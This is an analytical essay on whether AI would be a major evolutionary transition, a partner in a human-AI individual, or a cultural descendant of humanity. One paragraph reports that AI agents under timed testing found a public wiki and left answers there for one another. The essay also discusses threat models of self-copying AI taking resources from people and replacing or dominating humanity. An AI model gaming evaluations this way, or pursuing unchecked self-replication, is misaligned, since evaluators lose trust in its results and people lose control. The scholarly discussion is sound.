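An argument that self-designing AI will replace humanity therefore needs a further premise, such as that people will lose control of the computing power, or that AIs will take resources people need to live. Harris's proofs don't depend on who allocates the computing power, so they would still hold if AIs did. But the proofs don't establish how likely that is, or what would happen to people afterwards.

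## Whether advanced AI would be a major transition in evolution

Müller and colleagues subtitled their April 2026 paper "Threats of a new major transition in evolution". A major transition is a rare change in the organisation of living things or in how they store and pass on inherited information. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith published their theory of such changes in 1995. If advanced AI met the theory's criteria, people who call AI the next stage after humanity could point to a definite sequence with a rule for what belongs in it.

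### Eight transitions and two marks

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why an oak or a whale is so much more complex than a bacterium. In *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), they wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. They suggested that complexity rose in certain lineages through a series of transitions. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) adds that, in their view, any of these transitions could easily have failed to happen, and there may never be another.

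Major transitions typically have two features. The first is that entities that once replicated independently can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, and they now reproduce only inside the cells descended from that union. The second feature is a new way of storing or passing on information. Language is an example, because it lets a child learn from other people's experiences.

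The table lists the original eight transitions, as given in *Early evolution without a tree of life*. The column on wholes follows the philosopher Samir Okasha's essay *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which has the same title as the 1995 book. Okasha finds no new whole in three of the eight.

| Transition | Do independent entities become parts of a whole? | What is new in inheritance | Where the older entities are now |
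|---|---|---|---|
| Loose copying molecules to molecules in compartments | Yes | Genes in one compartment pass on together | In cells, as genes |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Yes | Linked genes | On chromosomes |
| RNA to DNA and protein | No | DNA stores the information, and a code translates it into proteins | RNA still works in every cell |
| Simple cells to complex cells with a nucleus | Yes | Genes in separate compartments of one cell | In the cell, as mitochondria |
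| Asexual to sexual populations | No | Offspring combine two parents' genes | Many organisms still reproduce asexually |
| Single cells to animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Dividing cells pass on their type, such as skin or liver | In bodies, as cells |
| Solitary animals to colonies | Yes | Signals and social learning | In colonies, as workers and queens |
| Primate societies to human societies | No | Language | In societies, as people |

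Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, shortened the list to seven. He treated chromosomes and sex as phases of other transitions, and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. He also distinguished limited transitions, in which new wholes formed and lasted but didn't diversify much, as with lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae. Whether a transition counts as major therefore depends partly on what happens long afterwards, so nobody could be sure of it while it was under way.

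### How parts stay together

Szathmáry also adopted David Queller's distinction between two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, as cells did in the first animals. They benefit from being a larger group and later divide up the work. In an egalitarian transition, different kinds of units combine their abilities, as the two microbes did in the first complex cell.

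Both kinds of transition face the same difficulty, because natural selection continues among the parts. A cell that keeps dividing when it should stop leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours, which may result in cancer. *The selfish ribosome* describes this lower-level selection as largely but not completely suppressed. Kinship is the main reason for this suppression in fraternal transitions. In egalitarian ones, it helps if neither partner can reproduce more by harming the other.

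West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, explain the effect of kinship with Hamilton's rule. A costly act of help can spread by natural selection if

$$rB > C$$

where *C* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. Cells that descend from a single cell are genetically identical, apart from new mutations, so *r* is about 1 and help pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between full siblings, *r* is normally one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. This fits the pattern that West and colleagues found. Permanent multicellular life arose only where daughter cells stuck together after dividing. Slime moulds, whose separate cells gather into a group when conditions are harsh, have remained single-celled for much of their lives.

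Unrelated partners can also come to share an interest. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera*, which pass from mother to offspring, so anything that helps an aphid breed helps its bacteria too.

West and colleagues say a transition in individuality requires that the parts can't reproduce outside the whole and that conflict among them is negligible. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but a queen can breed without her soldiers. Some stingless bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict within them. West and colleagues judge that humans meet neither condition.

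Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, disagrees about humans. He found that the size of the largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion over 12,000 years. The first city-states had more than ten distinct occupations, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and an American government list now has 5,412. He also argues that since the first cities, hardly any group has been able to leave its society and survive on its own. From this he hypothesizes that human society is becoming an individual with people as its parts.

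However, size, specialisation and dependence don't make a society a unit of selection. Rainey (2023) explains in the magazine *Max Planck Research* that selection can move to a higher level only if the wholes themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. States occasionally found colonies, but most of the growth Carmel measured occurred within single societies. A team of AI agents could likewise be large, specialised and inseparable without ever having a descendant.

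### Whether the list mixes different things

The biologists Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson worried in 2011 that the idea had become too broad. As Okasha reports their complaint, it sometimes seems to cover any event an author considers important. The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell objected in 2016 that the theory also leaves out some very important events, such as the rise of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere.

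Szathmáry replied to the charge of mixing that having two marks is "a feature rather than a bug", because the two kinds of change often depend on each other. For example, a body with specialised organs needs liver cells that produce more liver cells, which requires a form of inheritance that single-celled life did not need. Okasha accepts the link but would still keep only the mark about parts and wholes. He finds the idea of a change in how information is transmitted "murky", and thinks the events that would remain are probably similar enough to form a genuine kind. He considers it an open question whether one general theory could usefully explain them all.

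Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), including Szathmáry, say in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that the term "major transition" refers to two processes that often, but not always, coincide. Both sides could accept this. Anyone who calls AI a major transition therefore has to say which process they mean, since evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

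A third criterion comes from research on animal minds. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) says that an important feature of a transition is that it changes what can evolve afterwards. AI could easily meet this criterion, because designers can reach arrangements that no series of small mutations would. But genetic engineering would meet it for the same reason, and few people would call that humanity's successor.

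### Transitions in individuality keep the older units

If AI replaced humanity, that would not be a transition in individuality. Such a transition makes a new individual out of older ones, which must continue to exist for the new one to exist. An animal, for example, cannot exist without its cells. Rainey notes that mitochondria still have their own genome and still copy themselves, some two billion years after their ancestors began living inside other cells.

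Relatives that never joined the larger unit can also survive, as single-celled life has. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* warns against taking "transition" to mean that more complex organisms replace simpler ones, because the two come to coexist.

The idea of AI succeeding humanity as the ruling group resembles an older account of the history of life, which West and colleagues describe as an age of fishes, then of amphibians, then of reptiles. They object that it favours large plants and animals and explains each change separately. The theory of major transitions was meant to improve on this account, so it's odd to use its vocabulary for an age of humans followed by an age of machines.

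A successionist could reply that a transition might lead to a replacement. Some people might become parts of a new individual made of humans and AI, which might then outcompete everyone who had stayed independent until none were left. This scenario is coherent, but the independent humans would be replaced through competition with the new individual, not by the transition itself. Humans would also survive as parts of that individual, so the scenario doesn't cover an AI that killed everyone.

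Surviving as part of a larger whole isn't necessarily attractive, either. Worker ants in many species never breed, and a human body sheds millions of skin cells every day. The theory implies only that the parts persist as a kind, not that any particular part does well or keeps the freedom its ancestors had.

A transition could also happen among AI systems alone. If AI agents that once copied themselves independently could later do so only as members of a team, and those teams produced new teams, each team would be a new individual. Exact copies of one model might make this easier, since they would be as closely related as the cells of a body. But the teams would be successors to single agents rather than to humans.

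Today's teams of AI agents are far from a major transition. Most agents leave no descendants, so they have no independent reproduction to give up. An agent can also leave its team and work alone or in another, whereas a liver cell in nature cannot live outside the body it belongs to.

### AI as a new form of inheritance

The case for calling advanced AI a major transition is stronger on the criterion of how information is passed on. When an engineer copies a neural network's weights, the copy immediately has everything the network learned in training. Genes don't carry what a parent learned in its lifetime, and language carries only what one person can put into words and another can take in. A chess master can explain an opening to a pupil, for example, but the pupil must practise for years to play it well.

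Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which a system can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the number of possible types vastly exceeds the number of individuals that will ever live. A gene only 100 letters long has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences. Even if each weight in a neural network could take only two values, the number of possible versions of a network with a billion weights would be about 300 million digits long. Most of these versions would be useless, as most random genes would be.

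Having an astronomical number of possible versions can't by itself make AI special, because a long text or a large photograph has that too. The stronger argument is that weights preserve abilities as well as descriptions of them, and that engineers can alter those abilities and pass on the result. That is new enough to make AI a plausible candidate for a major transition in how information is transmitted. Whether it qualifies is still a matter of judgement, because the theory has no measure of how different a new way of transmitting information must be. Writing and printing also changed how people passed on knowledge, and neither has its own entry on the list of major transitions.

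The change from RNA to DNA is the best precedent for a transition that involves replacement. In early life, RNA probably stored genetic information and also did much of the chemical work of the cell. DNA then took over the storage, and proteins took over most of the work. Moravec forecast that machines would similarly take over the job of carrying culture. But RNA still carries messages from DNA and helps to build every protein. DNA also spread within lineages that continued, and all living things descend from them. If AI took over culture while humans died out, culture would continue in a new carrier, but the human lineage would end.

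### The claim about evolvable AI

In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI "could mark a shift in the units and substrates of evolution", and they call the result a possible "Life 2.0". The substrate, the material in which something evolves, would change from the chemistry of cells to computer hardware.

According to The Brighter Side of News, they see three early signs of a transition:

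- AI systems are becoming more complex.
- Developers are changing how AI systems inherit traits. They can add a small file of adjustments to an existing model, for instance, or combine the weights of several models.
- Teams of agents and groups of models are starting to work as units.

Growing complexity is weak evidence of a major transition, because it is what the theory was meant to explain rather than a criterion for a transition. Many lineages have become more complex without one. The new ways of combining models are relevant to inheritance, but they mostly extend what copying weights already made possible. The teams work as units, but this doesn't mean they reproduce as units.

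The biologist Rob Brooks reaches a similar verdict in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). He points out that all three trends also occur, on a smaller scale, in ordinary evolution, and concludes that they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. He thinks that a close enough symbiosis between humans and machines would definitely be one, because it would create a new kind of individual. This fits the theory, because humans would remain part of that individual.

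Brooks also thinks that an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify. But Szathmáry himself wrote in a 2015 paper that the origin of the first things that could copy themselves with inherited differences was not, by itself, an evolutionary transition, because Darwinian evolution could not begin until they existed. "Life 2.0" sounds like a second such origin, although the parallel isn't exact, since AI comes from people, who were already evolving. But if AI systems became a separate evolving population, they would exist alongside the units that evolve now. The transmissible dog cancer also became a separate lineage alongside existing ones, and biologists don't rank it with the origin of animals.

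Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't say that the transition has happened. The Brighter Side of News reports that AI has yet to cross two thresholds, since people still maintain the hardware and supply the power, and rules about deployment still limit how far AI systems can evolve. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three write that the critical milestone may be when AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity, and that this may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence. Reaching that milestone would be important even if "transition" turned out to be the wrong word for it.

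### Where the warning of replacement comes from

Szathmáry warns that AI may replace or dominate humans, and presents this outcome as a new major transition. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, the danger is that self-copying AI will "sooner or later" divert shared resources from people. That is ordinary competition. Grey squirrels took resources from red squirrels in much the same way, without any change in how squirrels are organised or inherit their traits.

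The comparison with the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen has the same limitation, because those bacteria did their harm through a waste product. The rise of oxygen is also absent from the list of major transitions, as O'Malley and Powell noted, so it illustrates how evolution can cause a catastrophe without a major transition.

Domination fits the theory somewhat better than replacement does. A body controls when its cells divide, and an ant colony can control which of its members breed. Carmel and colleagues discuss whether society could come to dominate people as an organism dominates its cells. AI might dominate humans in that way if people and AI systems became parts of one reproducing whole. AI could also dominate humans as a conqueror does, without the two forming such a whole, but the theory would offer no particular insight into that case.

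When Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry in July, they based their argument on precaution, deception and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves. They mentioned that one of them had helped to create the theory of major transitions, as a reason to take their judgement seriously, but they did not use the theory in their argument. This does not weaken their warning, because if uncontrolled copying is dangerous, it is dangerous whatever biologists call the result.

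But the competitive argument needs more support. A thousand AI systems that doubled in number every month would exceed a billion in 20 months, but only if they could find a million times as many computers to run on. People currently build those computers and keep the power stations going, so an AI that deprived them of what they need would soon stop running too. The warning therefore depends heavily on the threshold of self-maintenance. Until AI systems cross it, they can do serious harm but can't replace humanity for long. Once they could build and repair their own machines, "sooner or later" would depend on how much land, water and energy they used and on whether anyone could limit their growth.

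### Sutton's major transition

Richard Sutton also describes the arrival of designed intelligence as a major transition, but he means a change from things that replicate to things that others design. In Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions, there is replication both before and after the change. Cells replicated before there were animals, and they still replicate inside animals, which also reproduce. If Sutton's AIs stopped replicating altogether, selection would have no new individual to act on, and there would perhaps be no inheritance for a new system to carry.

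Sutton's use of "transition" is legitimate because it is an ordinary word and he ranks the change alongside the formation of stars and planets, which have no heredity. But his claim differs from Szathmáry's. Szathmáry is concerned that AI may begin to evolve as living things do, while Sutton expects design to take over from that kind of evolution. Someone who cites both in support of the same coming transition would be treating two incompatible forecasts as agreement.

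## Whether humans and AI could form one evolving individual

Paul Rainey thinks humans and AI could go through a transition in individuality together. AI would then join humans in a new individual instead of replacing them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, calls such transitions "imminently realizable". Carmel and colleagues, who introduced the journal issue containing the paper, put it in the issue's most speculative part.

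### The pond and the reeds

Rainey starts from a puzzle about all transitions in individuality. Newly formed groups of cells don't meet Lewontin's conditions. Selection among groups can't explain how groups came to meet those conditions, because it can't start until they are met.

His solution is ecological scaffolding, in which something outside a group makes it reproduce and pass on its traits before it can do so on its own. He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and must hold on to something to stay there. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat around it. Each mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from a surviving mat can then settle on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the surviving one because it grew from that cell. Because of the reeds, the mats vary, reproduce and have heredity.

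Selection now acts on mats as well as on cells. Fast-growing cells do best within a mat, but a mat of slower-growing cells that put some resources into glue will last longer and colonise more reeds. The mats may eventually stop needing the reeds, for example if the cells evolve a material that holds them together. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) call this last step endogenization.

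### Red and green bacteria

Rainey's 2023 paper includes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with nutrients and equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in the color of a fluorescent protein, red or green, so an even mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded 30 of the 60 communities and let each of the others reproduce by moving two samples of about 100 cells into separate fresh wells.

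In one version, they picked the 30 communities at random. The green cells grew faster, and after 35 cycles every community was green. In the other, they picked the 30 communities closest to an even mix, and after 35 cycles the communities were still mixed because selection among communities had outweighed the green cells' advantage within them.

In this experiment, the wells and the researchers were the scaffold, and the communities never had to manage without it. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) simulated that further step in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*. They started with 1,000 communities of red and blue cells and in each generation removed the 20% furthest from an even mix. At first, most communities became too red because red cells grew faster. Over time, the way the cells competed evolved until a community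 that started with an uneven mix would grow back to an even one.

The communities began to vary less in colour after about 1,000 generations, and their average colour reached the target by about generation 7,000. When the researchers then stopped both selection and mutation, most of the evolved communities stayed close to an even mix. Under the same conditions, the original communities became a single colour in fewer than ten generations.

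A scaffold's effect can also be temporary. Using a different model in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) found that groups could go back to their old behaviour if the scaffold disappeared too soon. If cells couldn't respond to one another, the new behaviour never outlasted the scaffold.

### An AI that passes from parent to child

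Rainey doesn't expect human societies to become individuals the way bee colonies have, partly because people would gain by breaking any group rules that put them at a large disadvantage. He thinks a person paired with an AI is a better candidate, because people already reproduce and law or custom could tie the AI's reproduction to theirs.

In Rainey's 2023 proposal, a law requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The child would inherit the parent's genes along with algorithms that had adapted to the parent over many years. These human-AI pairs would meet Lewontin's conditions, with the law serving the same function as the reeds. Rainey suggests that copying from one parent would work better than copying from both. Mitochondria normally come from one parent, and he argues that inheriting them from both would lead to harmful conflict between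 the two sets.

Parents already do something a little like passing on an AI when they give a child their old phone with the apps still on it. But people have also long handed down hammers, and Rainey considers the objection that a human and a hammer would then be just as good a candidate for one evolving individual. He accepts much of the comparison but replies that an AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that children would inherit AIs more reliably than hammers.

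### Three routes to a shared individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg returned to the idea in PNAS in 2025. The opening of their article, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a worldwide AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would advise people, mediate between them, learn from them and gradually shape what they do. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, outlines a future in which humans might supply energy and reproduction, and AI might handle information.

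It's hard to see how a whole built around an AI with no offspring could have offspring itself. Rainey addressed this in 2026 in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, where he separates three routes:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** People everywhere rely on a few AI systems, which companies keep retraining and updating.
- **AI lineages in partnership with humans.** AI systems copy themselves and evolve, and some of them form lasting partnerships with people, as two microbes did in the first complex cell.
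- **AI inherited as part of human development.** Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' systems, as in the 2023 proposal.

Rainey concludes that AI would not produce a new individual if it only persisted and did not reproduce. It could serve as a scaffold by influencing which people have children, but the combination of humans and AI would leave no descendants. Even in the extreme case he considers, where institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system, the humans alone would be reproducing. This narrows the 2025 argument, because the worldwide AI in that article could help a new individual form but would not be enough to make one.

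A single worldwide whole would also have no others of its kind to compete with. Bownds takes the 2025 article to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between culture-AI hybrids. Selection would then have several wholes to act on, but they would still need to produce offspring.

The other two routes could produce a new individual, because pairs of humans and AIs would have descendants. One is partnership with self-copying AI, which carries the risks of uncontrolled selection. The other is inherited AI, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate. He calls this kind of transition autogenic because the new part comes from within the lineage. Transmissible cancers also arose within a lineage but became separate from it. But in experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups came to help those groups reproduce, much as eggs and sperm do for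 animals.

Rainey adds that companies might begin to reproduce if they could store their routines and knowledge in an AI, copy it to a new site and hire new people there. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, points out that most organisations don't replicate now because training people and transferring a structure take so much effort. AI agents might greatly reduce that effort, and companies would then fit Lewontin's conditions much better than they do today. But although a new company would inherit its AI, it would still hire its people, and their children could work anywhere, so the human lineage would remain separate from the company's.

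According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the 2026 paper sets out how biologists could recognise such a transition if it happened. Rainey is not forecasting that it will.

### Whether AI affects how many children people have

Selection can act on people together with their AIs only if differences between the AIs lead to differences in how many children people have. Rainey notes that apps already influence people's health and their choice of partner. These influences could well affect how many children people have, but an influence that everyone shares can't drive selection. If the whole population used the same dating app and had 10% more children as a result, no version of the app would become more common relative to the others.

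Children also have to inherit the differences. Suppose some parents' AIs encourage large families and others discourage them. If every child receives a copy of a parent's AI, the AIs that encourage large families will become more common. If children choose their own AI at eighteen, the parents' AIs will affect how many children are born but not which AIs those children use.

Biologists can measure how much a host depends on its microbes by removing the microbes and seeing how much the host's fitness falls. The equivalent test for humans would compare how many children people have with and without AI. People had children for hundreds of thousands of years without AI, so we can't depend on it for reproduction yet. Rainey acknowledges that humans wouldn't fully depend on their devices at the start, but expects selection on human-device pairs to create that dependence quickly.

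### Human generations and yearly models

A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while AI companies often release several models in a single year. By the time today's babies have children, the AIs they grew up with will be long out of date. Rainey answers in his magazine essay that devices and operating systems can change as long as children inherit what the algorithms have learned about responding to people. This could partly work, because an AI's notes about a family could move to a new model as a text file. But notes, like prompts, can affect different models differently, so the child's AI could behave very differently from the parent's.

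The main problem, more than the difference in speed, is that most changes in people's AIs don't pass through families. The bacteria inside an aphid divide many times during its life, but they all descend from bacteria that its mother passed on. A new AI model, by contrast, comes from a company, which can give it to millions of unrelated customers on the same day.

The simulation by Doulcier and colleagues also suggests that selection on the pairs might be very slow. If a human generation lasts 25 years, 1,000 generations would take 25,000 years and 7,000 would take 175,000. The real times could be quite different, because the simulation relied on rare, random mutations, whereas people and AIs can also adapt to each other through learning and design. But the more they adapt in those ways, the less selection on the pairs explains the result. A government could impose Rainey's copying rule within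 a few years, so "imminently" reasonably describes when the scaffold could be in place, but it's a much less reasonable description of when an individual might evolve on it.

### Copying between unrelated users

*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and worms to study how the way bacteria reach their hosts relates to the hosts' dependence on them. Removing bacteria that pass mainly from parent to offspring reduced the hosts' fitness by 52% on average, while removing bacteria that hosts pick up from elsewhere reduced it by 21%.

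This is a correlation with clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm collects its bacteria from the sea in every generation but can't live without them. Some aphids reliably pass on a bacterium that protects them against enemies, yet lose little or nothing when researchers remove it. Strict inheritance from parents also seems unusual. *The evolution of transmission mode* cites a review of 127 kinds of bacteria that live with hosts, of which only 14 passed exclusively from parent to offspring.

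People mostly get their AI from a common supply, as tubeworms get their bacteria. Spreading this way could still make AI more helpful. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, found in their models that spreading between unrelated hosts can favour helpful microbes, for instance when hosts can choose their partners. The market for AI assistants works a bit like this, because people recommend the ones that help them. People might therefore come to depend heavily on AI without ever inheriting it. That would be a close partnership, but Bourrat and colleagues, including Rainey, stress that cooperation alone doesn't make a new individual.

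Rainey describes how people and the bacteria in their bodies would become a unit of selection if babies got the bacteria only from their mothers and never exchanged any later. An AI that people inherited this strictly could never receive an update from its maker. Looser inheritance might be enough for some selection on human-AI pairs, but every update sent to all users makes the pairs more alike and weakens the resemblance between parent and child.

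### What would count as evidence

If children's AIs resembled their parents' AIs more than their peers' AIs, that would be better evidence that a new individual was forming than heavy use of AI or distress at losing access to it, neither of which would show this. Researchers would also have to show that some inherited kinds of AI led to more surviving children. This would be difficult because rich families might have both better AIs and more money to raise children. Evidence of endogenization would be even harder to get, because the law that required copying would have to lapse and the human-AI pairs would have to keep reproducing together anyway.

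### One individual or one mind

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, the linguist Edward Ruoyang Shi (2026) asks what more a human-AI pair would need, beyond evolving as a unit, to think as one. Shi argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive individual, meaning a whole that maintains and revises its own picture of events. An oak tree reproduces and evolves as a unit without having a mind. Conversely, a person and an AI could come to remember and reason as one system without producing offspring pairs.

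Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, someone uses AI as a tool and could give it up without changing how they think. At the second, AI organises information for a person who still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, the two develop stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's. At the fourth, they share records, so what they do depends on their joint history. At the fifth, they maintain memories together and use them for many purposes, such as planning, conversation and judging how to feel about something. Shi thinks AI agents with lasting records may reach the fourth level, but that nobody has shown a case of the fifth.

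Whether a person and an AI have become one mind can be tested. If a woman corrected her AI's account of a family holiday, and the AI's reminders later changed how she remembered it and planned the next one, that would be some evidence for a shared memory. Shi also asks for ways of correcting errors that keep the human in control. That is a sensible rule for designing AI but an odd test of whether the two have become one mind, because they could be fully integrated even if the AI were in charge.

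### A successor that contains humans

A human-AI individual would not replace humanity, because humans would be part of it. It would have a better claim to be our descendant than an AI built from scratch, since its human part would have human parents. It would also continue the sequence of transitions in individuality. But the successor would then be the combined individual, with AI as only one part.

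AI could still take over the position that humans hold now. When two microbes formed the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns in the 2026 paper that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in control, and that humans could become like the mitochondria. In the Max Planck Institute's account, humans provide energy and AI handles information, which looks very much like the division of labour in the cell.

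Hochberg is less worried. In the institute's announcement, he says the change would not necessarily be threatening, because many past transitions took away the parts' autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". However, the parts of a stable whole are not necessarily stable themselves. Rainey expects that people today would be horrified by such a union, but that those born into it would hardly know what independence had been like.

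According to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process so that humans keep their agency, an option the ancestors of mitochondria didn't have. People can refuse to pass an AI on to their children, switch to another or delete the one they have. As long as people often do these things, the AI's reproduction won't be tied to theirs, and the two are unlikely to form a single evolving individual.

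## Whether AI is a cultural descendant of humanity

A lineage can continue through copying as well as through birth. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and if what they learn counts as an inheritance, AI could belong to humanity's cultural lineage without carrying any of our genes.

### Mind children

In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so that we could see them as "children of our minds". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he argued that a skill could move from brains to computers and still be the same skill, just as bridges kept the arch when they went from stone to iron, and radios kept their circuit design when they went from vacuum tubes to transistors.

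Language models suit this argument better than the robots Moravec had in mind, because most of what they know comes from human writing. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes them as "both products of cultural evolution and new agents" in it. They learn how people use language, as well as the proofs, recipes, jokes and quarrels people use it for. A defender can argue that an AI trained on human culture belongs to the human family, just as an adopted child belongs to her family without sharing its genes.

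Richard Sutton's version of this idea depends less on what AI learns from us. He told Patel that we can choose whether to consider AIs part of humanity. Rifat writes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that at a 2023 conference Sutton urged people to celebrate AI's achievements as extensions of our civilisation's progress, and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools.

Sutton's technical views weaken the cultural case, though. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake systems built on human knowledge. His example is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which he says improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. So the AIs he expects to succeed us would inherit less of our culture than today's language models do.

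### Culture as a second inheritance

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that individuals acquire from others and that can affect behaviour. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) sets out dual inheritance theory, in which people inherit both genes and culture, and each affects how the other evolves. In the standard example, dairy farming, adults who could digest milk had more surviving children where people kept cattle, so genes for digesting milk spread. An AI would inherit culture but not genes.

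Cultural inheritance is powerful because it accumulates. Patel gave Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal, so young hunters copy their elders, make small changes and pass on the result. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of the trial-and-error learning we share with other animals. If he is right, an AI could inherit all of human culture and still not inherit most of the human mind.

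Human genes normally pass only from parent to child. Culture can pass that way too (vertical transmission), but people also learn from their peers (horizontal transmission) and from teachers and other unrelated elders (oblique transmission). A language model learns from millions of authors, few of whom individually make a noticeable difference, and has nothing like two parents.

People also copy selectively. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) describes conformity bias, a preference for copying common behaviour, and prestige bias, a preference for copying high-status people. Training has rough equivalents of both. A phrase that appears often in the training text affects the weights more than one that appears once, and developers can make sources they trust count for more.

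In *Explaining Culture* (1996), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that copying explains less of culture than it seems to, because people mostly rebuild what they learn. In his view, their versions drift toward forms that human minds find easy or appealing, which he called attractors. For example, if someone tells the story of Little Red Riding Hood but forgets the grandmother's rescue from the wolf's belly, a listener who retells it may well put the rescue back in, even if he has never heard that part.

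Resemblance therefore doesn't prove inheritance. Sperber later argued that one thing is a copy of another only if it gets their shared features from the original. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Brinkmann and colleagues report that it rediscovered human strategies and then surpassed them. AlphaGo Zero got the rules of Go from people but not the strategies, even where it played exactly as people do. When a language model quotes a proverb, by contrast, it almost certainly got the proverb from us.

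### Memes and a third replicator

Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that culture has its own replicators, such as tunes and catchphrases, which he called memes. The idea explains why some pieces of culture, like chain letters, spread without doing people any good. Sperber objects that something people rebuild each time they pass it on is not a replicator. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) objects that Darwin's theory applies only to random variation, whereas people often think up new ideas deliberately.

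The second objection is too strict, since Godfrey-Smith showed that natural selection doesn't need random variation. But descent doesn't depend on how either dispute is settled. French would descend from Latin even if natural selection had played no part in how Latin changed.

Sperber's objection is also weaker for computers, because they copy files exactly. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defended memes in *The Meme Machine* (1999), later proposed a third replicator, after genes and memes, consisting of digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. She called its units temes.

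In June 2026, a large group of AI agents came close to Blackmore's description. OpenAI was testing them on timed questions when the agents found they could edit a small public wiki and began leaving answers there for one another. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the usernames the agents made up, such as Sector61ScoutJan12. The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them different. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too.

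The agents did the copying and varying themselves, but selection may have played no part. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced how common each piece was using a simulation without selection. In it, newcomers copied recent pieces at random and invented a new one 7% of the time. Similar models describe how the popularity of babies' names changes. The agents also built many of their names from ordinary English words, which came from human culture.

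Blackmore's sequence orders replicators by when they appeared, and a later replicator doesn't have to descend from an earlier one. Memes appeared after genes, for example, but a tune isn't a copy of a gene. Even if AI were a complete third replicator, the sequence could show at most that AI is a next stage, not that it descends from memes.

### What machines teach people

Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" in 2023 for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. They argued that AI was changing all three parts of cultural evolution by producing new ideas, teaching people, and selecting what they see on social media. One of their examples was professional Go, where the quality of human play hardly improved from 1950 until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and then rose suddenly.

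In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a change can outlast the machines that start it. They paid 1,155 people to play a game in which each player makes ten moves through a network and gains or loses points on each move. A player who avoids losses can earn at most 2,000 points, but one who accepts three early 50-point losses can reach moves worth 400 points each and earn 2,650.

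The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which had found the better strategy in about five minutes of training. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a human or a machine.

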